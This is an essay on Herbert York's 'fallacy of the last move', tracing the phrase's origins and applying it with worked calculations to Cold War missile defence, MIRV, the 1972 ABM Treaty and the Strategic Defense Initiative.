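# Herbert York and the fallacy of the last move in arms races

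## What the fallacy says and where the phrase comes from

The fallacy of the last move is the mistake of judging a new weapon, or any other measure against a rival, as if the rival will not respond to it. Someone who makes this mistake compares the present world with the same world plus the weapon, and prefers the second. But a rival left worse off by the weapon has a reason to find a countermeasure, such as decoys or extra warheads, so the right comparison is with the world after the rival has done so.

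The idea comes from the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Strategists of the time used the term "action-reaction" for the wider pattern in which one side's weapons programme prompts a programme on the other side. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) credits the best definition of the term to Robert McNamara, who gave it in a speech on 18 September 1967 as US secretary of defense. A planner commits the fallacy by failing to allow for the other side's reaction when deciding what to build.

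Herbert York (1921–2009), the American physicist associated with the argument, learned about weapons by running weapons programmes. He was the first director of the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, and then the Pentagon's first director of defense research and engineering, under Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy. His views shifted while he was still in office. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The Wisdom of Herb York*, he advised Eisenhower in March 1958 to accept a Soviet offer to suspend nuclear tests, and he watched the armed services pursue six missile programmes when he thought three would do. He later pressed for a complete test ban and for limits on missile defence, and from 1979 to 1981 he represented the United States at test ban talks in Geneva. He continued to argue against new weapons as an engineer, often granting that a system might work as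 designed but asking what the other side's designers would be doing in the meantime.

### More military power, less security

York first set out the argument at length with Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, in *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban* (Wiesner and York, 1964), published a year after the treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the oceans and outer space. Their main evidence is a series of casualty estimates. A Soviet attack could have caused millions of American casualties in the early 1950s, with fission bombs, tens of millions in the later 1950s, with thermonuclear bombs, and about 100 million by 1964, with missiles as well as bombers. American military power grew throughout this period. They thought the Soviet position was "similar but much worse". Their professional judgment was that this dilemma of rising power and falling security "has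 no technical solution", and that the great powers would make matters worse if they looked only to science and technology for one.

A better defence couldn't reverse the trend, partly because thermonuclear weapons require it to stop far more of the attack. In the Battle of Britain the defenders won by shooting down about 10 percent of the attackers, because at that rate a bomber and its crew delivered only ten loads of explosive on average before they were lost. If an attacker has ten thermonuclear missiles for every important target, and one hit per target is enough, a defence that stops 90 percent of the missiles fails completely. The ratio of attackers stopped to attackers that get through is 1 to 9 in the first case and 9 to 1 in the second. The two differ by a factor of 81, which Wiesner and York call two orders of magnitude.

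The other part is timing. Designers of defences can't begin until they know something about the offence, so they "must start the race a lap behind". The paper's example is SAGE, a system of detectors, computers and interceptors that the United States began in the early 1950s to protect North America from bombers. In principle it would have worked quite well against the offence of the 1950s, but the planners wanted it ready by the early 1960s. By then the attacking force included missiles as well as bombers, and SAGE depended on a few vital, poorly protected sites that the missiles could destroy, leaving the bombers unopposed.

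SAGE is a slightly awkward example, though, because the Soviet Union would very probably have built long-range missiles anyway. Soviet weapons advanced while SAGE was being built, which is not quite the same as advancing in response to it.

Wiesner and York's discussion of civil defence fits the fallacy better. A government that digs shelters for its whole population may only want to protect it. But they argued that military planners on the other side would have to consider the possibility that it was preparing to strike first and wanted its people under cover for the retaliation. American planners would be remiss not to view Soviet shelters the same way. People would also discover that fallout shelters do not stop blast, and then that fifteen minutes' warning is too short to fill blast shelters, so the next step would be shelters to live and work in. They could find "no logical termination"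 to this line of reasoning, the closest they came to speaking of a last move.

They did not conclude that research on defence should stop. They observed that work on defensive systems was "the best way to promote invention of the penetration aids" that defeat them. A country's own engineers may work out how to defeat its new defence before the enemy does. They wanted a political remedy, beginning with the treaty already in force and then extending to a ban on all tests.

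### Who said it first

The 1964 article does not contain the words "last move", and nobody seems to know who coined the phrase. The science writer Ann Finkbeiner tried to trace it in *The Fallacy of the Last Move HA!*, a 2025 post on the blog The Last Word on Nothing. She had heard the phrase years earlier from Sidney Drell, a physicist and veteran of the Cold War arms debates. The earliest use she could find was in something York wrote about missile defence in 1969.

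Finkbeiner does not name the text. The obvious candidate is York's August 1969 article in Scientific American, *Military Technology and National Security*. Its summary repeats the 1964 thesis, describing "the futility of searching for technological solutions" to a political problem, but does not use the phrase. York's book *Race to Oblivion* followed in 1970. In the passages that Arms Control Wonk reprints, York describes an anti-ballistic missile (ABM), an interceptor meant to destroy incoming warheads, as "simply another step in the arms race". He argues that it challenges the designers of offensive weapons, who usually respond with something deadlier. Those passages contain the whole argument, but not the phrase.

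York did not use the phrase "the fallacy of the last move" on 8 April 1970 either. In York (1970), *Herbert York's statement to Subcommittee on Arms Control, under Senate Foreign Relations*, he repeated the 1964 thesis almost word for word and explained to the senators how missile defences and multiple warheads had each prompted the other. He would have had every reason to use the phrase there if it had been his standing slogan by then. The 1969 date therefore rests on Finkbeiner's report, without a quotation from York to support it.

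The phrase is firmly documented by 1989, when York and the political scientist Sanford Lakoff published *A Shield in Space?*, a book on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Its subtitle ends with the charge that the administration "Succumbed to the Fallacy of the Last Move", and in the preface they call it "a patent fallacy" to suppose that a technological arms race can have a last move. A 1990 article, *SDI*, has the subtitle "Fallacy of last move in arms race". Its catalogue record gives the author's university, the University of California, San Diego, but no name. York and Lakoff both worked there, so either of them could have written it, as could someone else.

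Drell may well have got the phrase from York, or York from Drell. Lakoff and York thank Drell in their preface, and so few physicists advised Washington on these questions that the phrase could have spread among them in conversation before anyone printed it.

Drell explained the idea to Finkbeiner by comparing missile defence with the Apollo programme. Supporters of missile defence liked to point out that experts had doubted Apollo too. Drell answered that putting a man on the Moon was a technical problem, because "the moon didn't mind being landed on". It could not put out decoy moons, turn off its lights or run away. Missile defence was a human problem, since the other side would build countermeasures, and the first side would then have to counter those. Lakoff and York draw the same contrast when they write that Apollo "pitted man against nature, not against man". A record of solving hard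 engineering problems is therefore good evidence about whether a device will work against a fixed target, but much weaker evidence about whether it will work against a target that someone is redesigning.

### A worked example

A small calculation makes the error exact. The numbers are an illustration and describe no real weapon.

Suppose a country can build a weapon at a cost of 10. If the rival does not answer, the weapon brings a gain of 30, for a net value of +20. If the rival does answer, the gain disappears and the country loses a further 5, because it now faces whatever the rival has built. The net value is then −15. Let *p* be the chance of an answer. The expected value of building is

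20(1 − *p*) − 15*p* = 20 − 35*p*,

which is positive only when *p* is below 4/7, or about 57 percent. A planner who thinks an answer 80 percent likely should expect to lose 8 and should leave the weapon alone. The fallacy consists in setting *p* at zero and reading off +20.

A country can build the weapon without committing the fallacy. If the true chance of an answer is 30 percent, the weapon is worth 9.5 and the country should build it. A planner who valued it at 20 would also make the right decision, but through bad reasoning.

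### Why good forecasting does not end every race

The calculation has an assumption tucked inside it. It treats standing still as worth zero, which is only right if a country that holds back can count on its rival to hold back too. Suppose instead that the rival may build in any case, and that facing the rival's weapon without one of your own costs 40. The payoffs to one side are now these:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
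|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 0 | −40 |
| **Country builds** | +20 | −15 |

Building is the better choice whether the rival builds (−15 against −40) or holds back (+20 against 0). The rival faces the same table and reasons the same way, so both build and end up at −15, although both could have had zero by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The race would go on even if both sides had perfect foresight.

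To combine the two problems, keep *p* as the chance that the rival builds if the country builds, and let *q* be the chance that the rival builds even if the country does not. Building is worth 20 − 35*p* and holding back is worth −40*q*. A planner entirely free of the fallacy sets *p* at 1, which makes building worth −15, but building is still the better choice whenever *q* is above 3/8. York's warning therefore corrects the estimate of *p* but not of *q*, and much of the argument over the Cold War was about *q*.

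York argued in *Race to Oblivion*, in a passage Arms Control Wonk reprints, that American decisions had "set the rate and scale for most of the individual steps" in the arms race. That suggests the Soviet Union was mostly following, and a low *q*. Critics of arms control disagree. A contribution to the 2021 proceedings of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argues that US programmes since the 1960s were reactions to what opponents did, and that opponents have not matched American inaction with their own. Its clearest example is nuclear testing, where it says Russia did not match American restraint on tests that produce an explosive yield.

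Both pieces of evidence are limited. The United States usually went first, but that does not prove that the Soviet Union would otherwise have held back, and one case of unreturned restraint does not show that restraint never works. Both camps rely heavily on claims about what a rival would have done if its opponent had not built, which is hard to observe.

Scholars of earlier arms races have also moved away from explaining them by misjudgment. The encyclopedia entry *arms race* describes a shift of emphasis over two decades, from psychological bias to strategic calculation, in work on cases including the Anglo-German naval race before the First World War. McNamara's 1967 speech offers a small reason for similar caution about misjudgment as an explanation, because he described action-reaction so well in it and still endorsed a limited missile defence.

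The ecologist Garrett Hardin opened *The tragedy of the commons* (1968) by quoting the phrase "no technical solution" from Wiesner and York. He applied it to herdsmen who each gain by adding one more animal to a shared pasture and together ruin the grass. Even herdsmen who foresee this need a rule that binds all of them. Wiesner and York proposed a similar remedy, a test ban, which changes what each side can expect of the other in a way that a better forecast alone cannot.

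A planner who expects an answer may also be right to build because the answer will take time. Suppose the gain of 30 in the example arrives at 6 a year over five years, and stops when the rival's answer is ready. If the rival needs three years, the country gains 18, spends 10 and loses 5 afterwards, for a net gain of 3, but if the rival needs only two years, the result is a net loss of 3. A temporary lead can therefore justify building a weapon if it lasts long enough for the gains to outweigh what the country spends and later loses. However, the lead starts only when the weapon enters service, while the rival can start work on an answer as soon as it learns of the project. Wiesner and York thought large systems took so long to build that none could reach full deployment in secret. A rival who needs three years to answer a weapon that takes ten to build may finish before the weapon enters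 service.

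## Missile defence and multiple warheads, 1955 to 1972

In 1955, about a year after the United States began developing an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), the Army asked Bell Telephone Laboratories whether a defence could hit one in flight. Bell's engineers assumed they would have to intercept large, simple warheads one at a time, and concluded that radar, computing and rocketry had advanced far enough to do it. Work on an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) called Nike Zeus started late in 1956. Early in 1958, before Nike Zeus had been built, a Pentagon committee pointed out several ways to defeat it. An attacker could add decoys, radar-reflecting chaff and fragments of the missile's own fuel tank, make the warheads harder for radar to see, blind the radar with nuclear explosions, or put several warheads on one missile.

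York told this story to a Senate subcommittee on 8 April 1970, when the United States was about to deploy both an ABM and missiles with multiple warheads. He wanted the senators to help stop both, because he thought each "requires and inspires the other".

### A contest among American engineers

The designers of American missiles did not take defence very seriously at first. By 1960 the progress of Nike Zeus and signs of a large Soviet ABM effort had changed their minds, and they came to see multiple warheads as the best countermeasure. The early version sent several warheads and some light decoys by different paths to the same target area. Engineers soon found ways to aim each warhead at a separate target, which produced the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, or MIRV. York thought they took this step partly because it gave the attacker more options and made the defender's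 job harder. He also thought they liked it because it was complicated and expensive, and so a better way "of displaying their technological virtuosity".

York told the senators that this early work was not primarily an answer to any Soviet "provocation". American defence designers set a problem, American missile designers solved it, and the defence designers then had a new one. This fits the claim he and Wiesner made in 1964 that a country's own work on defence is the best way to discover how to defeat it. The usual action-reaction picture fits less well, because both the action and the reaction came from one country.

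### Seventy interceptors and five thousand warheads

In 1962 Premier Khrushchev and his defence minister boasted that the Soviet Union had solved the missile defence problem. By 1965 Soviet work on an ABM had gone far enough that, in York's account, the United States "felt compelled to react". It decided to deploy MIRV as the one certain way to get through Soviet defences. It wanted to protect its deterrent, meaning the forces that could still retaliate after a surprise attack.

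The Soviet Union had deployed about 70 interceptors by 1969, all around Moscow. York used the subcommittee's figures to estimate that the American response would add about 5,000 warheads to those aimed at the Soviet Union. If every interceptor worked, which he doubted, they would stop 70 of the additional warheads, or 1.4 percent. He ranked the Moscow ABM system among "history's most counter-productive moves".

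Soviet engineers were meanwhile testing a payload of three five-megaton warheads for their large SS-9 missile. York thought the American MIRV programme had probably stimulated the Soviet one. American defence officials projected how accurate and numerous these missiles might become, and concluded that they threatened the underground silos of the Minuteman, the main American ICBM. They wanted an ABM called Safeguard to protect the silos. A Soviet ABM had led to an American MIRV, which led to a Soviet multiple warhead, which led to an American ABM. York called this "one full turn around the spiral".

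The Russian specialists Alexei Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin have since supported the middle of this sequence. In a chapter discussed in South Asian Voices' *SAV Review Series*, they describe the Soviet Union intensifying its work on MIRVs to keep parity after the American decision. The reviewer still wanted independent research on why Moscow developed and deployed them. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Origin of MIRV* puts the first American MIRVs in service in 1970 and the first Soviet ones in 1975, an order at least consistent with the chapter's account.

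### Why each side thought its own MIRV harmless

Supporters of Safeguard saw no symmetry between the two programmes. They argued that the Soviet warheads made sense only as a way to destroy Minuteman missiles before launch, which suggested preparation for a first strike. American warheads, they said, were meant to get through a defence and were too small to threaten a silo. A five-megaton Soviet warhead had 25 times the yield of a 200-kiloton Minuteman MIRV warhead and 100 times that of a 50-kiloton warhead on Poseidon, the new submarine missile.

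York replied that accuracy matters much more than explosive power against a silo. The distance at which an explosion destroys a silo grows only with the cube root of its yield *Y*. The chance of success depends on how that distance compares with the typical miss distance *c*, so what counts is

∛*Y* / *c*.

Cutting the miss distance by a factor of 3 has the same effect as multiplying the yield by 3³, or 27, and cutting it by a factor of 4.6 has the same effect as multiplying it by about 97. York gave these multiples as 25 and 100, the two gaps in yield that supporters of Safeguard relied on. He calculated that a Minuteman warhead with a typical miss of an eighth of a nautical mile would have a 95 percent chance of destroying a silo, and that a Poseidon warhead would have the same chance with a typical miss of a sixteenth.

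American missiles in 1969 were commonly said to be accurate to about a quarter of a mile, so their accuracy needed to improve by a factor of two or four. Relative to range, accuracy had improved 400-fold in the 25 years since the German V-2. York thought any conservative Soviet planner would expect the remaining improvement fairly soon.

The American case may have been weaker than York realised. A 1982 table reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists gives the SS-9's three warheads 3.5 megatons each and a typical miss of one nautical mile. If those figures and the quarter-mile figure for American missiles are right, ∛*Y* / *c* was already about one and a half times as large for the Minuteman warhead, which made the supposedly harmless weapon better at destroying silos. American intentions weren't purely defensive either. In November 1964 defence officials told the Navy to include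 MIRV and better guidance in the design that became Poseidon, partly so that it could destroy hardened military targets.

### A defence against China

York also disputed the idea that the United States could build an ABM system against China without provoking the Soviet Union. McNamara had endorsed such a system in his 1967 speech on action-reaction. Arms Control Wonk reprints a passage in which he said that actions on either side, "or even realistically potential actions", trigger reactions on the other, whatever anyone intends. The University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* quotes him applying this to a heavy ABM system covering the United States, which he said would give the Soviets a strong motive to add enough offensive forces to cancel the advantage.

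McNamara's planning rules help to explain why. McNamara (1967) said in *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* that security depends on assuming "a worst plausible case" and still being able to destroy the enemy in return. The United States then had more than 2,200 nuclear weapons on alert. He estimated that 400 of them delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry. In December 1962 he had advised Kennedy to work out the strategic forces required, then "double it and buy it". If the other side's planners follow the same rule, they count the spare weapons as part of the threat and add a margin of their own.

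The government announced that McNamara's light ABM system would be called Sentinel and described it as a defence against the ICBMs China might have by the mid-1970s (LBJ Presidential Library, 2025).

York answered that the intended enemy made no difference. An interceptor could defend only a small part of the United States, and China, which would be trying blackmail rather than all-out war, could aim all its missiles at one place. Every area would therefore need enough interceptors to handle the whole Chinese force. If China had 100 missiles, the top of York's range, and the United States had 20 separate areas to defend (an invented number), it would need 100 interceptors in each, or 2,000 in all.

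A Soviet planner facing 2,000 American interceptors would need more than 100 warheads for each of the 20 defended areas to be sure of retaliating against all of them. That is over 2,000 warheads, all of which must survive an American first strike. If the strike would destroy half the Soviet warheads, the Soviet Union would need over 4,000. York put its existing total at more than 1,000. A defence against 100 Chinese missiles could therefore lead the Soviet Union to add thousands of warheads. York called this increase a "ratchet" because he expected it to be irreversible.

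### Launch on warning

The response York feared most was a change in procedure called launch on warning. The United States would detect an enemy launch, work out whether it threatened the Minuteman silos, and if so fire the missiles before the enemy's warheads arrived. York expected confidence in Safeguard to fade as it neared deployment, and military planners would then look for another way to save the Minuteman force. Launch on warning was the surest, quickest and cheapest way to do so.

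The whole process would have to take between a few minutes and perhaps 20. York told the senators that the decision would fall to a computer, a "pre-programmed President" or a pre-programmed delegate. No one would have time to find out whether the signals were a false alarm.

York thought American MIRVs and better accuracy were pushing the Soviet Union even harder in the same direction, because it kept a larger share of its deterrent in fixed silos. A Soviet system would need a hair trigger to respond in time and a stiff trigger to avoid firing by accident. American safety would then depend on how well Soviet computers recognised false alarms, and the United States could not ensure that they would. A planner who correctly predicted how many warheads a rival would build could still overlook this danger.

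### Would MIRV have come anyway?

York told the senators that the United States deployed MIRV because of the Soviet ABM. Two senior officials had already given Congress a different account, in testimony quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. John Foster, who held York's old post at the Pentagon, said in 1968 that planners first wanted MIRV to cover more targets. In 1961 and 1962 they had counted more aim points in the Soviet Union than they had Minuteman missiles. They found only afterwards that MIRV also worked against an ABM. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, said in 1969 that MIRV "was not related to Galosh", the Western name for the Moscow system, because Congress had begun paying for MIRV before anyone knew that Galosh existed.

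Budgets played a part too. *MIRV* (1976), a history from the Livermore laboratory, records that McNamara's limit on the number of missiles turned most of the pressure for improvement towards what each missile carried. The physicist Richard Garwin later explained that McNamara wanted more warheads in case the Soviet Union built an effective ABM, while the military wanted them to destroy more targets. A declassified American paper in the National Security Archive lists both benefits and projects a rise from 1,400 missile warheads in 1966 to over 4,000 by 1972, with no increase in launchers.

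York himself came to accept much of this. In *The Origins of MIRV* (1973), a SIPRI report on the programme's history, he concluded that several different military requirements had led to MIRV, and that any one of several arguments for deploying it would probably have been enough. He doubted that an administrative decision could have stopped its development. The Federation of American Scientists reasonably objects that a decision to deploy is a political act that people can refuse, however ready the technology is.

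Even so, the later report suggests that the Moscow ABM system probably provoked less than York told the Senate. If the United States would have deployed most of the added warheads for other reasons, the 70 interceptors around Moscow did not cause the increase of 5,000 that he cited. In the terms of the worked example, the chance that the rival, here the United States, would build anyway (*q*) was high. The system still looks like a bad investment, since it could do almost nothing against the force the United States deployed.

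### Was there a spiral at all?

The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked the wider action-reaction theory in two articles in 1974. He called it a "portentous tautology", and the complaint has some merit, because if even a potential action can trigger a reaction, almost any weapon can count as a reaction to something.

Wohlstetter's factual objection was more damaging. In *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) report his finding that the United States had tended to underestimate the pace of Soviet deployments. This contradicted the usual account, in which American planners exaggerated the Soviet threat, built too much, and so forced the Soviet Union to build. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne add that the total American stockpile peaked in the 1960s and then fell, and that American defence spending dropped 38 percent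 in real terms between 1968 and 1978 while Soviet nuclear forces grew enormously.

These figures are evidence against a general upward spiral, but they are less direct evidence against York's case. A stockpile can shrink while the number of warheads on long-range missiles triples, as the paper in the National Security Archive projected.

In *Understanding the Arms Race*, the strategist Colin Gray (1982) argued that the Soviet defence industry followed five-year plans and valued steady production, so it "lumbers rather than thrusts and parries". A major weapon takes about ten years to develop, and planners often can't know what the rival's weapon will look like by the time their response is ready. Gray accepted that the Soviet Union responded to large changes in American spending and that its forces adapted their tactics to particular weapons, but he found that major programmes responded very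 little to rival programmes.

Gray admitted a "near-total absence of direct evidence" about the motives behind individual Soviet weapons, which left both him and his opponents arguing from the weapons themselves. He also conceded that opponents of Safeguard had been right on one point, that the Soviet Union would deploy forces well suited to defeating it. But he thought it did so because its doctrine called for destroying American missiles with or without Safeguard.

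A Pentagon history of the competition up to 1972, which Trachtenberg and colleagues quote, found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and rejected sweeping claims about both action-reaction cycles and "inexorable Soviet designs". A 1995 study for the Pentagon concluded that the Soviet Union did respond to American advances in technology, but that the needs of its own defence industry mainly drove the growth in the number of its weapons. On this evidence, York was largely right that a new defence leads the other side's engineers to design around it, but his case for treating the size of each arsenal as a consequence of the other is much weaker.

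### The treaty of 1972

In Gray's account, the Soviet Union responded to Safeguard by negotiating. It was close to a decade behind in the technology, and an agreement let it avoid that competition. Some Americans had wanted a light ABM system to help in negotiations. Time's *The Missing Card* quoted a RAND Corporation expert who called the 1967 decision a sound diplomatic move because it gave the United States something to bargain with.

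Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It prohibited either country from defending its whole territory against ballistic missiles. Each side could have two ABM sites, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, and the United States kept the one at its silo field.

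Several clauses of the treaty covered moves that neither side had yet made. Both sides promised not to develop, test or deploy ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land, and not to give other missiles the ability to intercept strategic warheads. They agreed not to interfere with each other's means of verification, such as satellites, and set up a commission to settle doubts about compliance. York's ratchet had depended on planners preparing for the largest defence the rival might build, and the treaty limited how large that defence could be. The parties could still modernise their permitted systems and test new fixed, land-based ones at agreed ranges. Either could withdraw on six months' notice, as the United States eventually did.

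The limits on offensive weapons were much looser. A separate Interim Agreement, which the State Department (1972) described as "limited in scope and time", capped missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each. Opponents of the ABM, quoted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), had predicted that without American defences the Soviets would have "little excuse" to go on building ICBM sites. Instead, Soviet strategic warheads rose from roughly 2,000 in 1972 to 12,000 in 1990, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Myths About Missile Defense and the Arms Race*. At a symposium on the National Institute's study, Payne (2021) cited General Nikolai Detinov, a Soviet arms control official, who said that the ABM Treaty had freed resources for the next generation of ICBMs with MIRVs. Harold Brown, secretary of defense under President Carter, summed up the experience in 1979: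 "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build".

Critics treat this as proof that the Soviet Union did not reciprocate American restraint, and Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, makes the same argument about a century of arms control. But the United States had limited only its interceptors. It kept deploying MIRVs, and York had warned in 1970 that the Soviet Union would react to them. Both York and Gray would have predicted the growth in Soviet warheads, so it doesn't show which of them was right. A cleaner test came later, when the United States removed the multiple warheads from its own ICBMs. Trachtenberg and colleagues quote a former Pentagon official, Franklin Miller, who pointed out that Moscow did not do the same. That supports the critics, although by then both sides had had MIRVs for decades.

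The two governments could have tried to stop MIRV by banning flight tests of multiple warheads. Arms Control Wonk (2016) argues that such a ban was politically difficult but that each side could have monitored it without inspectors on the other's soil. According to Garwin, the United States never seriously considered giving up MIRVs, even after the treaty ruled out the large Soviet defence that was supposed to justify them. American officials argued that the Soviets would never agree, because the United States had already tested MIRVs and the Soviet Union had not.

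## The Strategic Defense Initiative and later missile shields

President Ronald Reagan reopened the question of defending the whole United States on 23 March 1983, eleven years after the ABM Treaty ruled it out. In a televised address he announced a research programme, soon called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), on whether defences could make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Its designers hoped to intercept Soviet missiles at every stage of flight, beginning with the few minutes while their boosters were still burning. Intercepting them that early would probably require weapons in orbit. Reagan wanted to protect people, not just missile silos, and he offered to share the results with the Soviet Union.

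According to Lakoff and York, Reagan made the decision with a few like-minded supporters and without consulting his cabinet. A study that the White House science adviser had requested before the speech found no technical reason to think that defences were more advisable than they had been in 1972.

Lakoff and York accused the Strategic Defense Initiative of the fallacy of the last move because of its goal, not because of poor consultation, which is a separate fault. A shield could make nuclear weapons obsolete only if the Soviet Union gave up trying to get through it. Lakoff and York quoted Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators of the ABM Treaty, on earlier attempts to win security through new weapons. After the hydrogen bomb, MIRVs and the cruise missile, Smith said, "the Soviets matched our developments, and we ended up less secure". The United States had likewise responded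 to better Soviet air defences by arming its bombers with missiles that they could release from a distance.

Lakoff and York expected the question of whether a shield was technically possible to stay open for many years, and they thought research on it deserved support. They objected to building weapons in space before the two sides had agreed on limits, because each side would then have every reason to defeat the other's system.

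### Countermeasures and replies

Supporters of SDI had thought about countermeasures too. Two papers from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, covered most of the ones that Lakoff and York later listed: *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* (1985) and Huber's *Moscow's Many Problems in Countering a U.S. Strategic Defense System* (1985).

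| Soviet countermeasure | Effect on the shield | Supporters' reply |
|---|---|---|
| Boosters that burn out in 60 to 90 seconds instead of three to five minutes | Interceptors in orbit have too little time to reach them | The extra fuel leaves less room for warheads, so Moscow needs more missiles, and at least ten years to deploy them |
| Missiles concentrated in one region | Few satellites are overhead at any moment, so the defender needs two or three times as many | Moscow would have to pay for almost entirely new bases |
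| Decoys | Interceptors go to waste on them | A decoy must match a warhead's size, shape and temperature, and a weak laser pulse would push an empty balloon further than a loaded one |
| Space mines and anti-satellite weapons | The attacker opens a hole in the shield and fires through it | Satellites could shoot back, change orbit or keep intruders at a distance |

Lakoff and York also pointed out that bombers and cruise missiles would fly underneath the shield, so the country would need a separate air defence.

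The Heritage Foundation's main argument was that cheaper and lighter electronics would help the defender far more than the attacker. The price of a basic computing circuit had fallen from about $10 in the late 1950s to two thousandths of a cent. A defence needs a great deal of computing to track thousands of objects, while missile designers had already achieved 97 percent of the accuracy they could hope for.

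Neither paper commits the fallacy, since both consider the Soviet response and judge it too slow or too expensive. In the terms of the earlier worked example, they argue for a low *p*. Huber went further and thought Moscow unlikely to develop countermeasures vigorously, because it could not be confident that they would work. That seems too hopeful, since a government afraid of losing its deterrent may well pay for a doubtful countermeasure, or for several at once. Even the programme's technical director, Louis Marquet, said that the Soviets could have fast-burning boosters by the time the United States could deploy its first interceptors in orbit.

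### Nitze's test

Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, proposed that a defence should go ahead only if it could survive a direct attack and if extending it cost less than overcoming it. The ratio of these two costs is called the cost-exchange ratio. If it favours the defender, an attacker who builds more missiles wastes money and so has a reason to stop. A defence that met both conditions could in principle be a stable last move.

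Lakoff and York took an example from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical questions. If a battle station in orbit can destroy 30 boosters, and each booster costs the attacker $50 million, the station breaks even at

30 × $50 million = $1.5 billion.

Countermeasures lower this limit. If the attacker concentrates its missiles so that the defender needs three stations to do the work of one, each station must cost no more than $500 million. A full comparison would also include what the attacker pays to concentrate its missiles.

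The office running SDI adopted looser criteria. It put "military effectiveness" first, meaning the defence should stop enough warheads to make an enemy reluctant to strike. The system now needed only "adequate" survivability. It also had only to "discourage" the enemy from adding weapons, a condition the office called "much more than an economic concept". An attacker does consider more than price, but the new wording gave no figure at which a system would fail the criteria.

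Nitze's own version was also hard to apply. The OTA wrote that "nobody knows how to calculate" the ratio, "let alone demonstrate" it to the Soviets. Engineers had built many missiles and knew what they cost, but nobody had built a battle station, so its cost was harder to estimate.

The estimates of the George C. Marshall Institute, which favoured SDI, show how much depended on guesses. The institute calculated that an interceptor working above the atmosphere would cost about $4.2 million per object destroyed, after allowing for misses, while a Soviet warhead cost $20 million. If sensors could pick out the real warheads, the cost ratio was about 5 to 1 in favour of the defence. If ten decoys accompanied each warhead and the sensors could not tell them apart, the defender would spend $42 million to stop one warhead, a ratio of about 2 to 1 in favour of the attacker. Even that ratio may understate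 the attacker's advantage, because an attacker who already owns the warhead has to buy only the decoys.

The defence analysts Barry Blechman and Victor Utgoff allowed for a Soviet response, assuming that by the time a shield was ready, Soviet boosters would burn for 90 seconds and be based closer together. They estimated that the space-based part would need at least 60,800 interceptors and cost at least $460 billion, compared with the Marshall Institute's estimate of 11,000 interceptors for $68 billion. The two studies also used different prices and designs, so the Soviet response accounts for only part of the gap.

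### What the first phase would have bought

By 1987 the programme was aiming for an early first phase that would intercept between 11 and 30 percent of Soviet warheads. Its director, General James Abrahamson, told the Senate that March that it would cost $50 billion to $60 billion. In February 1988 he put the cost at $75 billion to $150 billion, and that summer he offered a smaller version for $69 billion.

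Supporters argued that the system, though it could not shield the population, would make a Soviet first strike too uncertain to attempt. The Marshall Institute calculated that against a defence that stopped 90 percent of warheads, the Soviets would have to aim 38 at each target to be as sure of destroying it as they were with two against no defence. Attacking the more than 1,000 important military targets would therefore take more than 38,000 warheads, and the Soviets had at most about 10,000.

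The institute did not publish its arithmetic, but assuming that each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying an undefended target roughly reproduces the result. The target then has a 4 percent chance of surviving two warheads. If a defense lets only one warhead in ten through, each warhead fired has an 8 percent chance of destroying the target, and it takes about 39 to reduce the target's chance of survival to the same 4 percent (0.92³⁹ ≈ 0.04).

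The same method gives a much less impressive result for the first phase. The attacker needs four warheads per target if the defence stops 30 percent of them, and three if it stops 11 percent. The Soviet Union already had enough warheads for either. The argument about uncertainty is reasonable for a very good defence, but it gives little support to the one the programme proposed to build first.

### Building to make the rival spend

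A government might build a defence because it expects its rival to respond. If the rival is poorer, paying for the response could hurt it more than paying for the defence hurts the builder. Colonel Simon Worden, a former deputy to Abrahamson, argued that Soviet countermeasures would take longer to build than critics thought and cost more than the Soviets could afford.

This makes Nitze's test less strict but doesn't remove it. If the defender's economy is twice as large as the attacker's, the defender can spend up to twice as much without bearing a heavier burden. If it must spend three times as much, its burden is one and a half times the attacker's, and the plan backfires. One Soviet source quoted by the Heritage Foundation claimed that countermeasures would cost only 1 or 2 percent as much as the shield. That was surely propaganda, but even if countermeasures had cost ten times that much,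 the United States would have been exhausting itself.

Lakoff and York doubted that Moscow would give way. Soviet leaders controlled the economy, badly wanted parity, and could use the American threat to demand sacrifices from their workers.

Some supporters later credited SDI with helping to bankrupt the Soviet Union, which collapsed in 1991. For that to be true, the Soviets would have had to spend heavily in response. If Colin Gray was right that major Soviet programmes barely responded to American ones, SDI can't have driven up their cost by much. A better case for SDI is that it gave Moscow a reason to negotiate. Lakoff and York conceded that it had stimulated arms talks, because the Soviets wanted to trade cuts in missiles for limits on space weapons. Reagan refused that trade at the Reykjavik summit in 1986.

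### From SDI to withdrawal from the treaty

Congress gave SDI $16.2 billion for fiscal years 1985 to 1989, compared with the $26 billion planned. None of its space weapons entered service. The Clinton administration closed the programme in 1993 and turned to defences against shorter-range missiles.

The next national missile defence had a smaller aim. As the Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* recounts, a 1999 law committed the United States to defending its territory against a "limited" missile attack, and the interceptors that followed were meant to stop missiles from North Korea and Iran. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. The military later placed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California.

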